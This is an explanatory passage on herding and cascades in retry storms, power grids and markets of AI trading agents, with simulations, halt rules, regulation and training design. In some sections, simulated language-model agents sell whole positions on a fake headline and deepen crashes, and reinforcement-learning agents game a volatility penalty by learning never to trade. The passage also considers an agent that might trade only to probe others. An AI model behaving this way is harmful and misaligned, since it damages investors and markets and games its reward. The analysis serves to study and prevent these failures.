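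When these measures fail, the server can shed load by refusing some requests immediately. A quick refusal uses much less capacity than an answer that arrives after the client has given up. OpenAI ended an outage of its own by shedding load and disabling some retries. But shedding can discard real work. When GitHub limited incoming events during another outage, on 6 August 2026, it could not replay some of them automatically afterwards, and users had to trigger them again. On 26 August its engineers first set the limits slightly too high to protect the database fully and had to adjust them by hand.

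### Why markets do not have these labels

The E-mini's order book does not identify traders, and a program that sells because the price fell sends the same kind of order as one that sells because of news. A retry can carry the same identifier as the original request because it repeats that one request. Adding identifiers to orders would not help much, because a sale may be a reaction to hundreds of earlier trades and a news story at once. Traders also have reasons to hide why they are selling, whereas a client gains little from disguising a retry if the server would otherwise return the stored result.

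Stop-loss orders are a partial exception. When the exchange holds the order, it has a record that a fall in price will trigger the sale. CME's five-second pause in 2010 relied on those records.

Whether anyone can require labels depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes agents run by one organisation, agents from several organisations under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet with no central authority. GitHub can require its own services to label retries, and an exchange or broker could write a labelling rule for its members. On the open internet, a service can ask for labels but has to allow for clients that leave them out or fill them in wrongly.

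AI agents may make retries harder to recognise. In the outages above, the repeated attempts came from ordinary code, even where the affected product was an AI service. A conventional program retries by sending the same request again. An agent built on a language model might reword the request, use a different tool or ask another agent to try, and each attempt could arrive with a new identifier. To link these attempts, the agent's software would have to attach one identifier to the whole task.

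### What a change in frequency says about its cause

Grid operators have to work out whether a sudden change comes from a lost power plant or from many devices disconnecting together. In an alternating-current grid, the frequency falls when generation is too low to meet demand and rises when generation exceeds demand. It is normally 50 cycles per second (50 Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. Voltage is more local and depends on nearby equipment.

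Like a price, frequency shows only the total imbalance between supply and demand. Losing a 1,000-megawatt (MW) power plant initially lowers it about as much as the disconnection of 1,000 MW of rooftop solar panels. Operators receive live measurements from large plants, so they can usually find a lost one within seconds, but they rarely have such data for rooftop panels. When panels disconnect, the homes beneath them draw power from the grid instead, which looks to operators like a rise in demand.

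Germany discovered in time that its grid rules could cause a mass disconnection of solar panels. In the mid-2000s, the rules required solar inverters, the devices that connect panels to the grid, to switch off at once if the frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was sensible while solar power was scarce. By about 2011, inverters with this setting could supply several times 3,000 MW, the largest sudden loss that the continental European grid kept fast reserves to cover. On a sunny day, a small surplus of power could have pushed the frequency past 50.2 Hz and made them all switch off together, causing a much larger shortage.

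The new rules made inverters reduce their output gradually above 50.2 Hz, by 40% for each additional hertz. If inverters are producing 10,000 MW and the frequency reaches 50.21 Hz, the grid loses 40 MW under the new rules, compared with all 10,000 MW under the old one. In 2012 the government also ordered local grid operators to refit several hundred thousand older installations.

### Virginia, July 2024

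On 10 July 2024, demand from data centres in northern Virginia fell by about 1,500 MW within a short time. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets grid reliability standards, traced the loss to a fault on a single high-voltage line.

After a fault, automatic switches disconnect a line and then reconnect it, because many faults clear by themselves. This fault did not clear, so the switches at the two ends kept reconnecting and disconnecting the line, and the voltage nearby dropped six times in 82 seconds. Data centres have batteries to cover such drops, and their control systems counted them. At some sites, three drops within a minute caused the control system to move the data centre to backup power and keep it there until a person reconnected it.

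The reconnection attempts were in effect retries, but the data centres' equipment counted them as separate disturbances. All six voltage drops came from one broken line, but counted separately they looked like strong evidence of an unreliable grid. A label on each reconnection attempt, or a counter that grouped drops by source, would have supported a different conclusion. The data centres protected their own computers, but their combined response left the grid with too much power, and frequency and voltage rose until operators brought the voltage down.

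### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power at 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025. The Spanish government and a panel of European grid experts both found that excessive voltage had spread from plant to plant.

Many power plants can hold the voltage down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth without doing useful work. That day, too few plants could adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed. Earlier in the half hour, operators had calmed swings in power and voltage with steps that also raised the voltage, and then plants began to disconnect.

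Each plant's protective equipment measured a high voltage and disconnected the plant to prevent damage. Once disconnected, a plant that had been absorbing reactive power no longer did so, which raised the voltage at neighbouring plants, and their equipment disconnected them too. Some plants appear to have disconnected before the voltage reached the level at which the rules allowed disconnection. As generation disappeared, the frequency fell and the grid lost its connection to France. Less than half a minute passed between the first large disconnection and the collapse.

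An operator who watched only the frequency would have seen a shortage of power and might have looked for a failed plant. Voltage was the better clue because it was rising while plants were disconnecting. But half a minute was too short for a person to find the cause and act.

Fixed rules in inverters, battery systems and protective equipment produced the reactions in these grid events, and none of the events involved an AI model. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes hypothetical scenarios in which AI agents that trade electricity could herd in a future grid.

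| | What the devices measured | What they did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| German inverters (a risk found in advance) | Frequency above 50.2 Hz | Would all have switched off at once | A small surplus of power would have been enough |
| Virginia data centres, 2024 | Several voltage drops within a minute | Moved to backup power and stayed there | One faulty line, reconnected repeatedly |
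| Iberian power plants, 2025 | High voltage | Disconnected one after another | Too little control of voltage, made worse by each disconnection |

### How far physical measurements settle the question

Frequency and voltage are firmer evidence than a share price because any device can measure them, false reports do not change them, and engineers can check them against the output of individual plants. Traders cannot check a share price this way because they have no instrument that measures fundamental value.

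A correct measurement can still mislead, as happened at a Google data centre in the London region on 20 October 2026. The site normally had two power supplies, A and B, but B was disconnected for repairs when a damaged underground cable cut off supply A. The controller that should have started the emergency generators checked both supplies for voltage and detected it on B. That reading was accurate, but the sensor was on the far side of an open switch, so the power could not reach the building. The generators never received a start signal, and the batteries ran out within minutes. Staff tried to switch to another supply remotely, but the controller blocked that too because of the same reading.

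Google Cloud (2026) reports that the site had a standby controller, but it ran the same program and used the same sensors, so it provided no independent evidence. Checking the position of the switch would have provided some, and Google has since added this check. The power cut also caused customers' software to move work to neighbouring data centres all at once, which overloaded some of their services.

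A trader who realises that a price fell only because of other traders' reactions can wait for it to recover, but a power grid operator has to respond to a cascade even after diagnosing it correctly. If 10,000 MW of solar panels disconnect for no good reason, the operator has to replace that power or cut off customers. The cause still matters for the next step, because undamaged panels can reconnect much sooner than a broken power plant can return to service.

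Errors are also harder to reverse than in financial markets. Exchanges cancelled many of the worst trades of 6 May 2010, but restoring power after a blackout doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose medical equipment stopped. Yet a power plant can't safely stay connected through every disturbance, because excessive voltage can destroy its equipment before anyone has identified the source.

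## Deciding what to do while the cause is uncertain

An agent often has to act before it knows why a price has fallen. If it can estimate the probability that a real event caused the fall, it can compare the expected cost of selling with the expected cost of holding.

Suppose the drug company's shares have fallen from $100 to $95. If nothing has happened, an agent that sells now and buys back at $100 loses 5% of the original price. If the regulator has rejected the drug, the price will fall another $8, to $87, so an agent that holds loses 8%. With *p* as the probability of a true event, selling costs 5(1 − *p*) on average and holding costs 8*p*. Selling is better if

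8*p* > 5(1 − *p*), which simplifies to *p* > 5/13, or about 38%.

Acting on a report that is probably false can still be profitable, as with buying on an unconfirmed report, but less often once most of the price movement is over. The timing of trades alone will rarely justify a sale, since only about one in ten of the detector's "news" results in the earlier example was correct.

The rule so far tells the agent to sell everything or nothing, which is right only if its own sale doesn't move the price. Suppose that selling the whole holding would lower the average sale price by $4, and selling half would lower it by $2. If the agent sells a fraction *f*, its average gain over holding, per share it owns, is

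*f*(13*p* − 5) − 4*f*²,

which is largest when *f* = (13*p* − 5)/8. An agent that is 50% sure should sell about a fifth of its shares, and one that is 80% sure should sell about two-thirds. At 50%, selling everything would be worse than selling nothing. The three language models that sold their whole position on one unsourced headline were making this mistake, unless they were almost certain that the headline was true or their sales were too small to matter.

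### When similar agents sell first

The threshold of 38% assumes that the agent gets $95 for its shares. If many agents decide to sell in the same minute, only the first few get that price. For an agent that sells at price *s*, the threshold is (100 − *s*)/13.

| Price the agent gets | Probability of a true event needed to justify selling |
|---|---|
| $95 | 38% |
| $93 | 54% |
| $90 | 77% |
| $87 | 100% |

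Selling below $87 is a mistake even if the regulator has rejected the drug, because the price is already lower than the rejection justifies.

An agent can protect itself with a limit order, which sells only at a stated price or better. If an asset is worth $100 without the suspected event and $13 less with it, an agent that is 50% sure the event is real should set its limit at 100 − 13 × 0.5, or $93.50. But if the agent treats every further fall in price as new evidence of the event, it will keep lowering its limit, even when its own copies caused the fall.

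### A simulated market of agents that decide alike

Wang and Saxena simulated what happens when hundreds of agents sell without such a limit. Their market runs for an hour in one-second steps and has one asset, which is worth $100 throughout. Value traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, and sell at the same rate when it is above. Each share of net selling lowers the price by 0.04 cents in calm conditions and by up to five times as much after a volatile minute.

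Each agent manages 300 shares for one investor. Every four minutes, it buys, sells or holds with the probabilities that the researchers had measured for Luna, DeepSeek or Gemini in their headline test. Four minutes is roughly how long TradingAgents, a widely used academic design, needed for one decision. When an agent sells, it sells all its shares in one order. The agents start their cycles at different moments.

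Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrives:

- A fake headline about an SEC investigation reaches about 14 in 15 agents. On its own it lowers the price by 0.1%.
- A program sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, which lowers the price by 2.6%.
- A larger program sells 220,000 shares over five minutes, which takes the price down 9.2% before it recovers, much as in 2010. Wang and Saxena call this the outside crash.

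A fall to at least 5% below the asset's value counted as a flash crash, and each setting was run 50 times. The fake headline caused a flash crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 30% with 150, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. Luna and Gemini agents gave similar results.

The speed of the agents' selling explains much of this. The 400 agents own 120,000 shares, the same number the smaller program sells. The program sells 200 shares a second, and value traders buy at that rate once the price is $2.50 below value. The agents' orders arrive within four minutes, at about 470 shares a second, and value traders don't buy that fast until the price is about $5.80 below value. The orders also arrive unevenly in lots of 300, and after a volatile minute a single lot can move the price by 60 cents. At its lowest point, the price was down 9.6% on average, and the agents' investors ended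 5.2% worse off than if they had held.

The agents also made price falls worse when there was no false report. With 300 DeepSeek agents, the smaller sell program became a flash crash in 94% of runs. With 400, the outside crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents had no effect on either shock because Luna never sold on price alone. The result for Gemini is much less certain, since each probability came from only nine answers. When Wang and Saxena redrew those answers at random, 800 Gemini agents caused a flash crash in anywhere from 0% to 100% of sell-program runs.

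### What each control did

Wang and Saxena then gave the agents three controls, separately and together. The first two are halt rules, fixed rules outside the AI model that stop an agent from acting when a measured value crosses a limit.

The fast halt blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute, without waiting for a language model to reason about the cause. The hard limits stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position and cap its holding at 300 shares. Corroboration lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

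They separately tested Limit Up-Limit Down, the pause that US exchanges apply to individual shares. A share's price may not move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If it stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes.

The table gives the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

| Control | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
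| Market without agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Fast halt | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

Corroboration removed the effect of the headline but didn't help with the other shocks, in which the agents were reacting to prices. It also has to work for nearly all the agents. When it failed for half of 400 agents, perhaps because a second outlet had copied the first, the headline still caused a flash crash in 88% of runs. The fast halt and hard limits together prevented those crashes too.

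The exchange pause never started in 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. The limit that triggers it is 5% below the average price over the last five minutes. That average falls along with the price, so a fall spread over a few minutes can reach 8% without starting a pause. For example, if the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 over four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the limit is $91.96. The steeper outside crash did trigger the pause, about twice per run, but the agents still deepened that crash.

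The fast halt's success depended partly on its sensitivity. It triggered when the price fell within a minute by more than three times its usual one-minute variation, a threshold of only about 20 cents under the market's settings. One agent's order moves the price by 12 cents, so two or three sales close together were enough. In calm hours, when there was no shock, the rule halted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times an hour and Gemini agents 2.4 times. Each false halt lasted ten minutes, so Gemini agents were kept out of the market for up to 24 minutes of every calm hour. Raising the trigger to five times the usual variation reduced the false halts to 0.2 and 1.5 an hour. With this higher trigger and the hard limits in place, the price fell at most 1.5 percentage points further than in a market without agents.

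### Loss limits that sell

A stop-loss order has the same purpose as the hard limits, but it sells the position instead of stopping the agent. When Wang and Saxena replaced the hard limits with stop-losses at the same 3% threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. The first sales pushed other agents past the threshold, and their sales triggered more. The fast halt could not help because stop-loss sales bypassed it.

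A real share would be unlikely to fall that far. The simulated price falls in proportion to the number of shares sold, so selling all 120,000 within a second would lower the price by $48 even in calm conditions. Real investors also buy at different prices and choose different triggers, which would spread out the sales. But the direction of the result is credible, because stop-loss orders made the falls in both 2010 and 2013 larger.

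A limit that only stops trading leaves the investor holding a share that may keep falling. Wang and Saxena tested this by lowering the asset's true value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6–11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held. With the fast halt and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Most of the uncontrolled sales must have been ones the threshold formula rules out, because they were made at prices lower than the bad news justified.

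This result depends heavily on the value traders, who know the new value at once and always have money to buy. In a real market, buyers may be as confused as the agents. The price may also adjust slowly to bad news, in which case an agent that sells early avoids a real loss. An investor who has borrowed against the shares may have to sell at any price.

The simulation is simplified in other ways. It has only one asset, so selling cannot spread between markets as it did in 2010. Its market is also thin, since selling $12 million of shares over ten minutes lowers the price by 2.6%. Deeper markets need proportionally more agents for a crash. In a market five times as deep, 1,500 agents caused a flash crash in every headline run. That is about 1% of Robinhood's agent accounts, but those accounts would all have to hold the same stock and use the same model.

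### Spreading sales over time

Much of the damage comes from orders arriving together, so one remedy is to make agents act at different times. When each agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, the headline caused a flash crash in 13% of runs with 400 agents, down from 100%. With 600 agents, it still caused one in 97% of runs. Splitting each sale into four orders over one cycle prevented every flash crash with 200 agents but none with 400. Both measures raise the number of agents needed for a crash but don't remove the danger.

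When 400 DeepSeek agents decided every minute instead of every four, the outside crash deepened to 35.9%. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning time so it can react sooner to a fall may therefore increase its owner's losses, unless a halt rule is also in place.

Spreading sales over days is a stronger version of the same remedy. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulated automated wealth managers that invest many clients' money in 20 large US companies. The agents make decisions by following written rules, without a language model. Half of them reduce their holdings when the market becomes more volatile, and 30% halve their holdings once a client has lost 15%.

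In the main test, the agents manage 5% of the market. Kohli measured how far their own trading moved the whole market over five-day periods, and recorded the fall that was exceeded in only 1% of periods. Without remedies, that fall was 1.4% in one set of runs. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

| Remedy | Change in the fall |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular model providers | 0% (±5) |
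| Much more tailoring to each client | +6% (±3) |
| A large random error added to each agent's opinions | +12% (±4) |
| Each trade spread over five days | −24% (±6) |
| Different settings for each agent's risk rules | −52% (±6) |
| A cap on the agents' total daily trading in busy periods | −35% (±4) |
| The last three together | −63% (±4) |

Using more model providers did not help because an agent with a low opinion of one company usually sells its shares and buys another's. Such trades crowd agents into or out of particular stocks but hardly move the market as a whole. The risk rules, by contrast, make agents sell everything at once, whatever their opinions. This result depends largely on how Kohli built the agents, and a language model that decided to move all its clients into cash would behave differently.

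Having more providers limited the fall in prices when false information reached only one provider's agents. Prices fell by up to 1.05% when that provider had 80% of the market, but by 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. When the information reached everyone, the number of providers made almost no difference. Wang and Saxena found much the same in their simulated market, which still crashed in every headline run with 400 agents divided among three models. But this mix of agents deepened the outside crash less than DeepSeek agents alone did, because the Luna agents did not sell in response to price changes.

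*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through theory. It argues that keeping agents' interactions independent prevents them from giving up their own judgement to follow a crowd, but that using different underlying models does not.

The best remedy in Kohli's model depends on why agents sell. When they sold because of volatility, giving them different settings reduced the damage by 65%, while slowing their trading reduced it by 19%. When they sold because of a client's losses, slower trading reduced the damage by 34% and different settings reduced it by 8%. A firm that wants to sell when a client reaches a loss limit could therefore spread the sale over several days, though the client would stay exposed to further falls in the meantime.

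Kohli's percentages are less certain than their narrow ranges suggest, because the ranges reflect only chance differences between runs. Kohli's model assumes a figure for the share of the market that agents manage, and it leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. It also takes its correlation between models' opinions from Ross and colleagues, so it does not independently confirm their result.

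### When halting removes the buyers

In both simulations, the agents do harm mostly by selling, but the 2010 flash crash grew partly because automated traders stopped buying. According to testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, many of these traders depend on accurate data and stop trading when it looks wrong. Regulators had found that firms installed automatic stops for this purpose. Each of these halt rules protected its owner, but together they helped empty the order book.

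The effect of a halt therefore depends on what the agent would otherwise have done. Stopping an agent that is about to sell its investor's shares relieves a falling market, but stopping a market maker removes bids that would have met other people's sales. Wang and Saxena recommend that a halted agent also cancel its less important waiting orders. If those orders are bids, cancelling them would repeat the withdrawal of 2010. A better rule for a falling market might block new sales but leave existing bids in place, with a fixed limit on how much the agent can buy. The agent's owner would then take a market maker's usual risk of buying shares just before they fall further.

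A market-wide halt avoids this problem because buyers and sellers stop together. In testimony for Nasdaq, Noll (2010) pointed out that CME's five-second pause was effectively market-wide because nearly all trading in S&P futures took place there.

### Whether traders rush to sell before a pause

An expected trading halt gives traders a reason to sell early. An agent that sees a 30% chance that an event is real should hold and wait for more evidence, but waiting is less useful if trading may stop before the evidence arrives. If many agents reason this way as the price nears the trigger, their selling sets off the halt, which economists call the magnet effect. Private halt rules with different triggers would give traders no single price to sell ahead of, but exchanges publish their rules.

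The best evidence on single shares comes from *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017), which compares 195 pauses on Nasdaq between 2010 and 2014 with 1,755 large price moves from before the pauses existed. In the half hour before a pause, prices were more volatile than in the earlier moves, as the magnet effect predicts. For about half an hour afterwards, volatility was twice as high, and the gap between bids and offers was wider.

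The pauses also did some good. They tended to end the run of rising or falling prices, and traders used them to place orders against the trend. Those orders indicated the later price soon after the pause began, so having a pause seems to matter more than how long it lasts. CME's five-second pause in 2010 is consistent with this finding.

Part of the extra volatility may come from comparing moves of different sizes, since larger moves are naturally more volatile. Until 2013, a share had to move 10% within five minutes to cause a pause, but the earlier moves had to exceed only 5%.

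Other studies disagree. *Statistical Properties and Pre-hit Dynamics of Price Limit Hits* (2015) reports that researchers have found a magnet effect in Korean shares but the opposite in US Treasury bond futures, where prices tended to turn back near the limit. *The illiquidity network of stocks in China's market crash* (2020) found that sell orders soared and bids vanished as shares neared their daily limit, which it treats as a magnet effect. But ordinary panic would produce the same pattern, so the pattern alone is weak evidence of a magnet effect.

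US exchanges halted all stock trading four times in March 2020. The World Federation of Exchanges (WFE) found that traders held back just before the halts, which is evidence against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before a halt. The WFE's members run such halts, so it has an interest in the answer. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the trigger, but that it was hard to tell what would have happened without a trigger. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found higher volatility when trading resumed, along with more buying of the shares that had fallen most.

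The studies suggest that pausing trading in a single share probably adds some volatility but still helps to stop a run of falling prices. The evidence on market-wide halts comes from four cases in one month, too few to show whether they help. Simulations often can't answer the question either, because many leave out traders who hurry to sell before a halt. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that daily price limits and trading halts prevent falls about equally well, but none of its simulated traders behaves this way.

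### What existing rules require

Regulators already require fixed controls on automated trading. In the United States, Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers that trade on an exchange or give customers access to one. The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires these brokers to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and to catch duplicate orders and those with an unreasonable price or size. The broker must have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer's AI agent cannot switch them off. The broker must review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify them.

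These checks probably would not have stopped the simulated headline crash. Each of the 400 agents sold 300 shares that its investor already owned, at close to the current price. No single order was too large, duplicated or unaffordable. The crash came from the combined selling, which limits on each customer do not measure.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), known as RTS 6, is the EU's main rule for firms that trade by algorithm. It requires a firm to be able to cancel any or all of its waiting orders immediately, on every exchange it uses. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, says a single decision should be enough to do this, and also advises gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorderly markets. RTS 6 also requires checks before each order, live alerts for disorderly trading, and checks on the firm's risks afterwards. A separate regulation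 requires exchanges to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have a way to manage volatility.

The US introduced market-wide trading halts in 1988, after the Dow fell 22.6% in one day in October 1987. According to IEX's *Price Discovery During Market Wide Circuit Breakers (Part 1)* (2020), these halts had occurred only once before 2020, on 27 October 1997. Under the current rules, a fall of 7% from the previous day's close stops trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day (MarketBeat, 2020).

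Published designs for AI trading agents fall short of these requirements. None of the 15 that Wang and Saxena reviewed includes a described way to stop trading without waiting for the language model. Seven have public code, and none of those enforces a loss or position limit outside the model. They are research prototypes that cannot place real orders by themselves, so a broker's controls would still apply to anyone who connected one to an account. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

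None of the rules for brokers and trading firms limits the combined trading of many customers' agents across several brokers. Kohli's cap on total trading would, but no single firm has the total. Each platform could report just the sum of its clients' trades to a shared system, which would combine the sums and add random noise so that nobody could work out what any one client had done. In simulations with ten million clients, a cap based on the noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the cap on an extra 23% of days.

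## Training agents to tell the difference

Halt rules limit the damage when an agent misjudges a fall, but they do not improve its judgement. A developer could try to improve it by showing the agent thousands of sudden price changes and correcting its answers about their causes, but price changes with known causes are hard to find.

### Why past prices are a poor teacher

Market records rarely include the reason a price moved. Studies have linked from 1% to more than 95% of price jumps to news, so an agent trained on one study's labels would mostly learn that study's definitions. Records also leave out who was trading. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, notes that no available data show which traders rely on which algorithms, so a developer can't reliably label other agents' reactions either.

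Large crashes are rare, and the best-known ones are a biased sample. The falls of 2010 and 2013 are famous partly because prices recovered within minutes, so an agent trained on them would learn that steep falls reverse. A larger dataset also adds fewer cases than it seems to. *Agentic AI in Automated Markets* (Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues, 2026) used about 17,250 hourly prices for each of three cryptocurrencies. All three had their worst hour at the same time, on 10 October 2025, when one lost more than a quarter of its value, so the three falls are closer to one example of a crash than to three.

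Recorded prices also do not respond to the agent's trades. If an agent practises on a recording of 6 May 2010 and sells 20,000 E-minis at 2:40, the price falls exactly as it did that day. It would fall the same way if the agent bought, so the agent can't learn how its own sales move the price. *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies* (Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2019) describes this as a key weakness of replaying market data. Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) confirmed it in *LOB-Impact Benchmark* by adding large orders to a replay of Nasdaq trading and finding no detectable price impact.

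### Simulators in which the designer knows the cause

In a simulated market, the designer decides whether an event happens and so knows the right answer before trading starts. *ABIDES* (Byrd and Hybinette, 2019) introduced a simulator in which tens of thousands of trading programs can send orders to an exchange. Each program can have its own delay in reaching the exchange, so a designer can include both fast and slow traders.

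According to *Neural Stochastic Agent-Based Limit Order Book Simulation* (2023), fundamental value in ABIDES comes from outside the market, and some of the simulated traders observe it and trade on it. According to *Explaining Agent-Based Financial Market Simulation* (2019), that value can follow real market data or drift around a long-run average with occasional large jumps called megashocks, which are external events.

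*ABIDES-MARL* (Cheridito, Dupret and Wu, 2025) extended the original ABIDES training interface, which allowed only one learner, so that several agents can learn in the same market. Each episode, or practice run, starts with a new fundamental value. An informed trader knows this value, while market makers see only the total of everyone's orders and must work out how much of the buying reflects information. When the agents could learn only simple strategies, prices moved gradually towards the hidden value, so the market makers had learned to extract information from orders. But the uninformed traders in that market bought and sold at random, and it is easier to tell information from random trading than from the trades of thousands of programs reacting to the same price.

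Other simulators concentrate on how trading moves prices. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (Noble, Rosenbaum and Souilmi, 2026) describes one that keeps a gradually fading record of recent buying and selling, so a large order moves the price and part of the move later reverses. *CrashGym* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) simulates a crash without news, in which one account sells a large amount while fundamental value stays constant. Market makers may then withdraw bids, and an indebted trader may have to sell. The designer can switch these reactions off.

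A simulator can also produce many versions of a rare case. *Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (2026) simulated a crash 500 times with 100 agents, whose behaviour varied between runs. But all 500 runs share one set of assumptions, so an agent that learned from them could still be unprepared for a different kind of crash.

### A training episode, step by step

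An episode for training an agent to judge causes could run as follows:

1. The simulator draws an external event or none. If there is an event, it also draws the effect on fundamental value, which can be zero, as with a forced sale.
2. It draws a true report, a false report or no report. A real event can go unreported for several minutes.
3. It draws the other agents, including trend followers, market makers, indebted funds and copies of the learner, in numbers that change from episode to episode.
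4. The market runs. The learner can trade, wait or look for confirmation.
5. Ten seconds, one minute and four minutes after the first sharp move, the learner states the probability that an external event has changed the share's value, and estimates by how much.
6. The simulator scores these answers against what it drew, and scores the learner's trades separately.

The simulator can also be used to measure how much of a fall came from reactions. Suppose it generates bad news that would lower the price by 1%, but the price falls 5%. The designer runs the episode again with the same news but stops the other agents from seeing prices or one another's trades. If the price now falls 1%, reactions caused the other four percentage points. Both runs have to use the same random draws, or chance could explain part of the difference. CrashGym keeps the draws the same by fixing each random number in advance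 for a particular step and trader, so an extra order in one run does not change later draws.

The simulator draws the event before trading starts, so the learner cannot make its own answer come true, as a performative forecast can. But it can still affect the evidence. If it were rewarded only for correct answers, it might sell heavily just to see how others respond. Scoring its trades as well penalizes such experiments.

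### Scoring the answer and the trade

Training should score an agent's stated probability with a proper scoring rule, which gives the agent the best average score when it states its actual estimate. A common choice is the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance that the regulator has rejected the drug. The last column shows what happens if the designer forgets to square the difference.

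| Stated probability | Brier score if rejected | Brier score if not | Average Brier score | Average without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The agent does best under the Brier score by answering 30%. If the error weren't squared, the best answer would be 0%, so training would teach the agent to claim certainty whenever it thought one answer was more likely.

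Developers should score the trade separately from the estimate. In the earlier example, selling was worthwhile only if a rejection was more than 38% likely, and holding cost $8 a share if the rejection was real. An agent that answers 30% is right to hold, given its estimate. If the drug was rejected, its estimate scores 0.49 and it loses $8 a share. An agent that answers 90% and holds also loses $8 a share, but its estimate scores 0.01. A developer who looked only at profits would miss that the second agent needs a better trading rule rather than better estimates.

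Profit also leaves out the harm an agent does to others, so an agent rewarded only for profit would learn to join any cascade it recognised early enough. The designer could rerun each episode without the agent and subtract a penalty from its reward if it had made the fall deeper.

The share of training episodes that contain a real event also affects the agent's estimates. If half of them do, the agent learns to assume a 50% chance before it weighs the evidence. Suppose it later answers 80% in a market where real events cause only 5% of such moves. Going from 50% to 80% means the evidence multiplied the odds by 4. Multiplying the market's actual starting odds of 1 to 19 by 4 gives a probability of about 17%. This correction works only if real events and false alarms each look the same in the market as they did in training.

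### What researchers have trained so far

Aldridge and colleagues trained three kinds of trader by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and repeats those that earn more reward. All three earned reward for returns after trading costs. The "rational arbitrageur" lost reward for volatility and frequent trading. The "manipulator" earned extra reward for trading a lot, and the "herd-follower" earned extra reward for holding a coin whose price had been rising.

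The herd-followers most often had hours with losses above 2%, though these spells were short. The manipulators had the fewest, but theirs lasted longest. Aldridge and colleagues call these spells stress episodes and draw tentative lessons for regulators from them, but they are losses on each agent's own position, not disturbances in the market. Each agent trained alone on recorded prices, which its trades could not move, so the manipulators could not manipulate the market. According to the results section, the findings rest on one training run per set-up, although the methods section describes averages over five.

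The study's "attributions" measure which inputs influenced an agent's decisions, not what caused a price to move. They show, for instance, that the herd-follower relied mainly on the price trends over the previous 24 and 4 hours.

In two of the study's three markets, a version of the arbitrageur learned to hold nothing, because that was an easy way to avoid the penalty for volatility. An agent penalised heavily for joining cascades could fail in the same way, by learning never to trade.

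Market makers have a stronger reason to learn about causes, since they lose money to better-informed customers. In *Multi-Level Market Making with Reinforcement Learning*, Cheridito and Weiss (2026) trained a market-making agent in simulated markets where some traders act at random and others follow imbalances between buying and selling. Adversarial training adds an opponent that is rewarded when the learner loses, so the learner practises on the conditions it handles worst. *Robust market making via adversarial reinforcement learning*, cited in *When and How Order-Flow Interventions Work After Dealers Adapt* (2026), applies this method to market makers.

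Training against adapting opponents does not guarantee a robust agent. In one of Cheridito and colleagues' tests, a trader had to buy 1,000 shares over 20 rounds from market makers that had learned simple strategies. In all 12 set-ups, a schedule designed for fixed price impact cost more than buying equal amounts each round. The trader that had learned alongside the market makers bought nothing in two set-ups and paid more than the equal-amounts schedule in the other ten, because the other agents had learned to exploit it.

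Lu and colleagues tested whether language models make better decisions after experimenting on a simulated crash. GPT-5.6 Luna had to choose between making an indebted trader halve its position before the crash and placing a standing bid. The researchers simulated both options and calculated Luna's regret, the amount by which its choice fell short of the better one. Average regret fell from 8.9 to 3.8 when Luna could experiment on another version of the same market. It fell to 6.5 when every experiment returned the same figures from an unrelated crash, and the difference between 3.8 and 6.5 could be due to chance. Luna may therefore have benefited partly from seeing what any simulated crash looks like. The researchers did not retrain the model or ask it what caused the crash.

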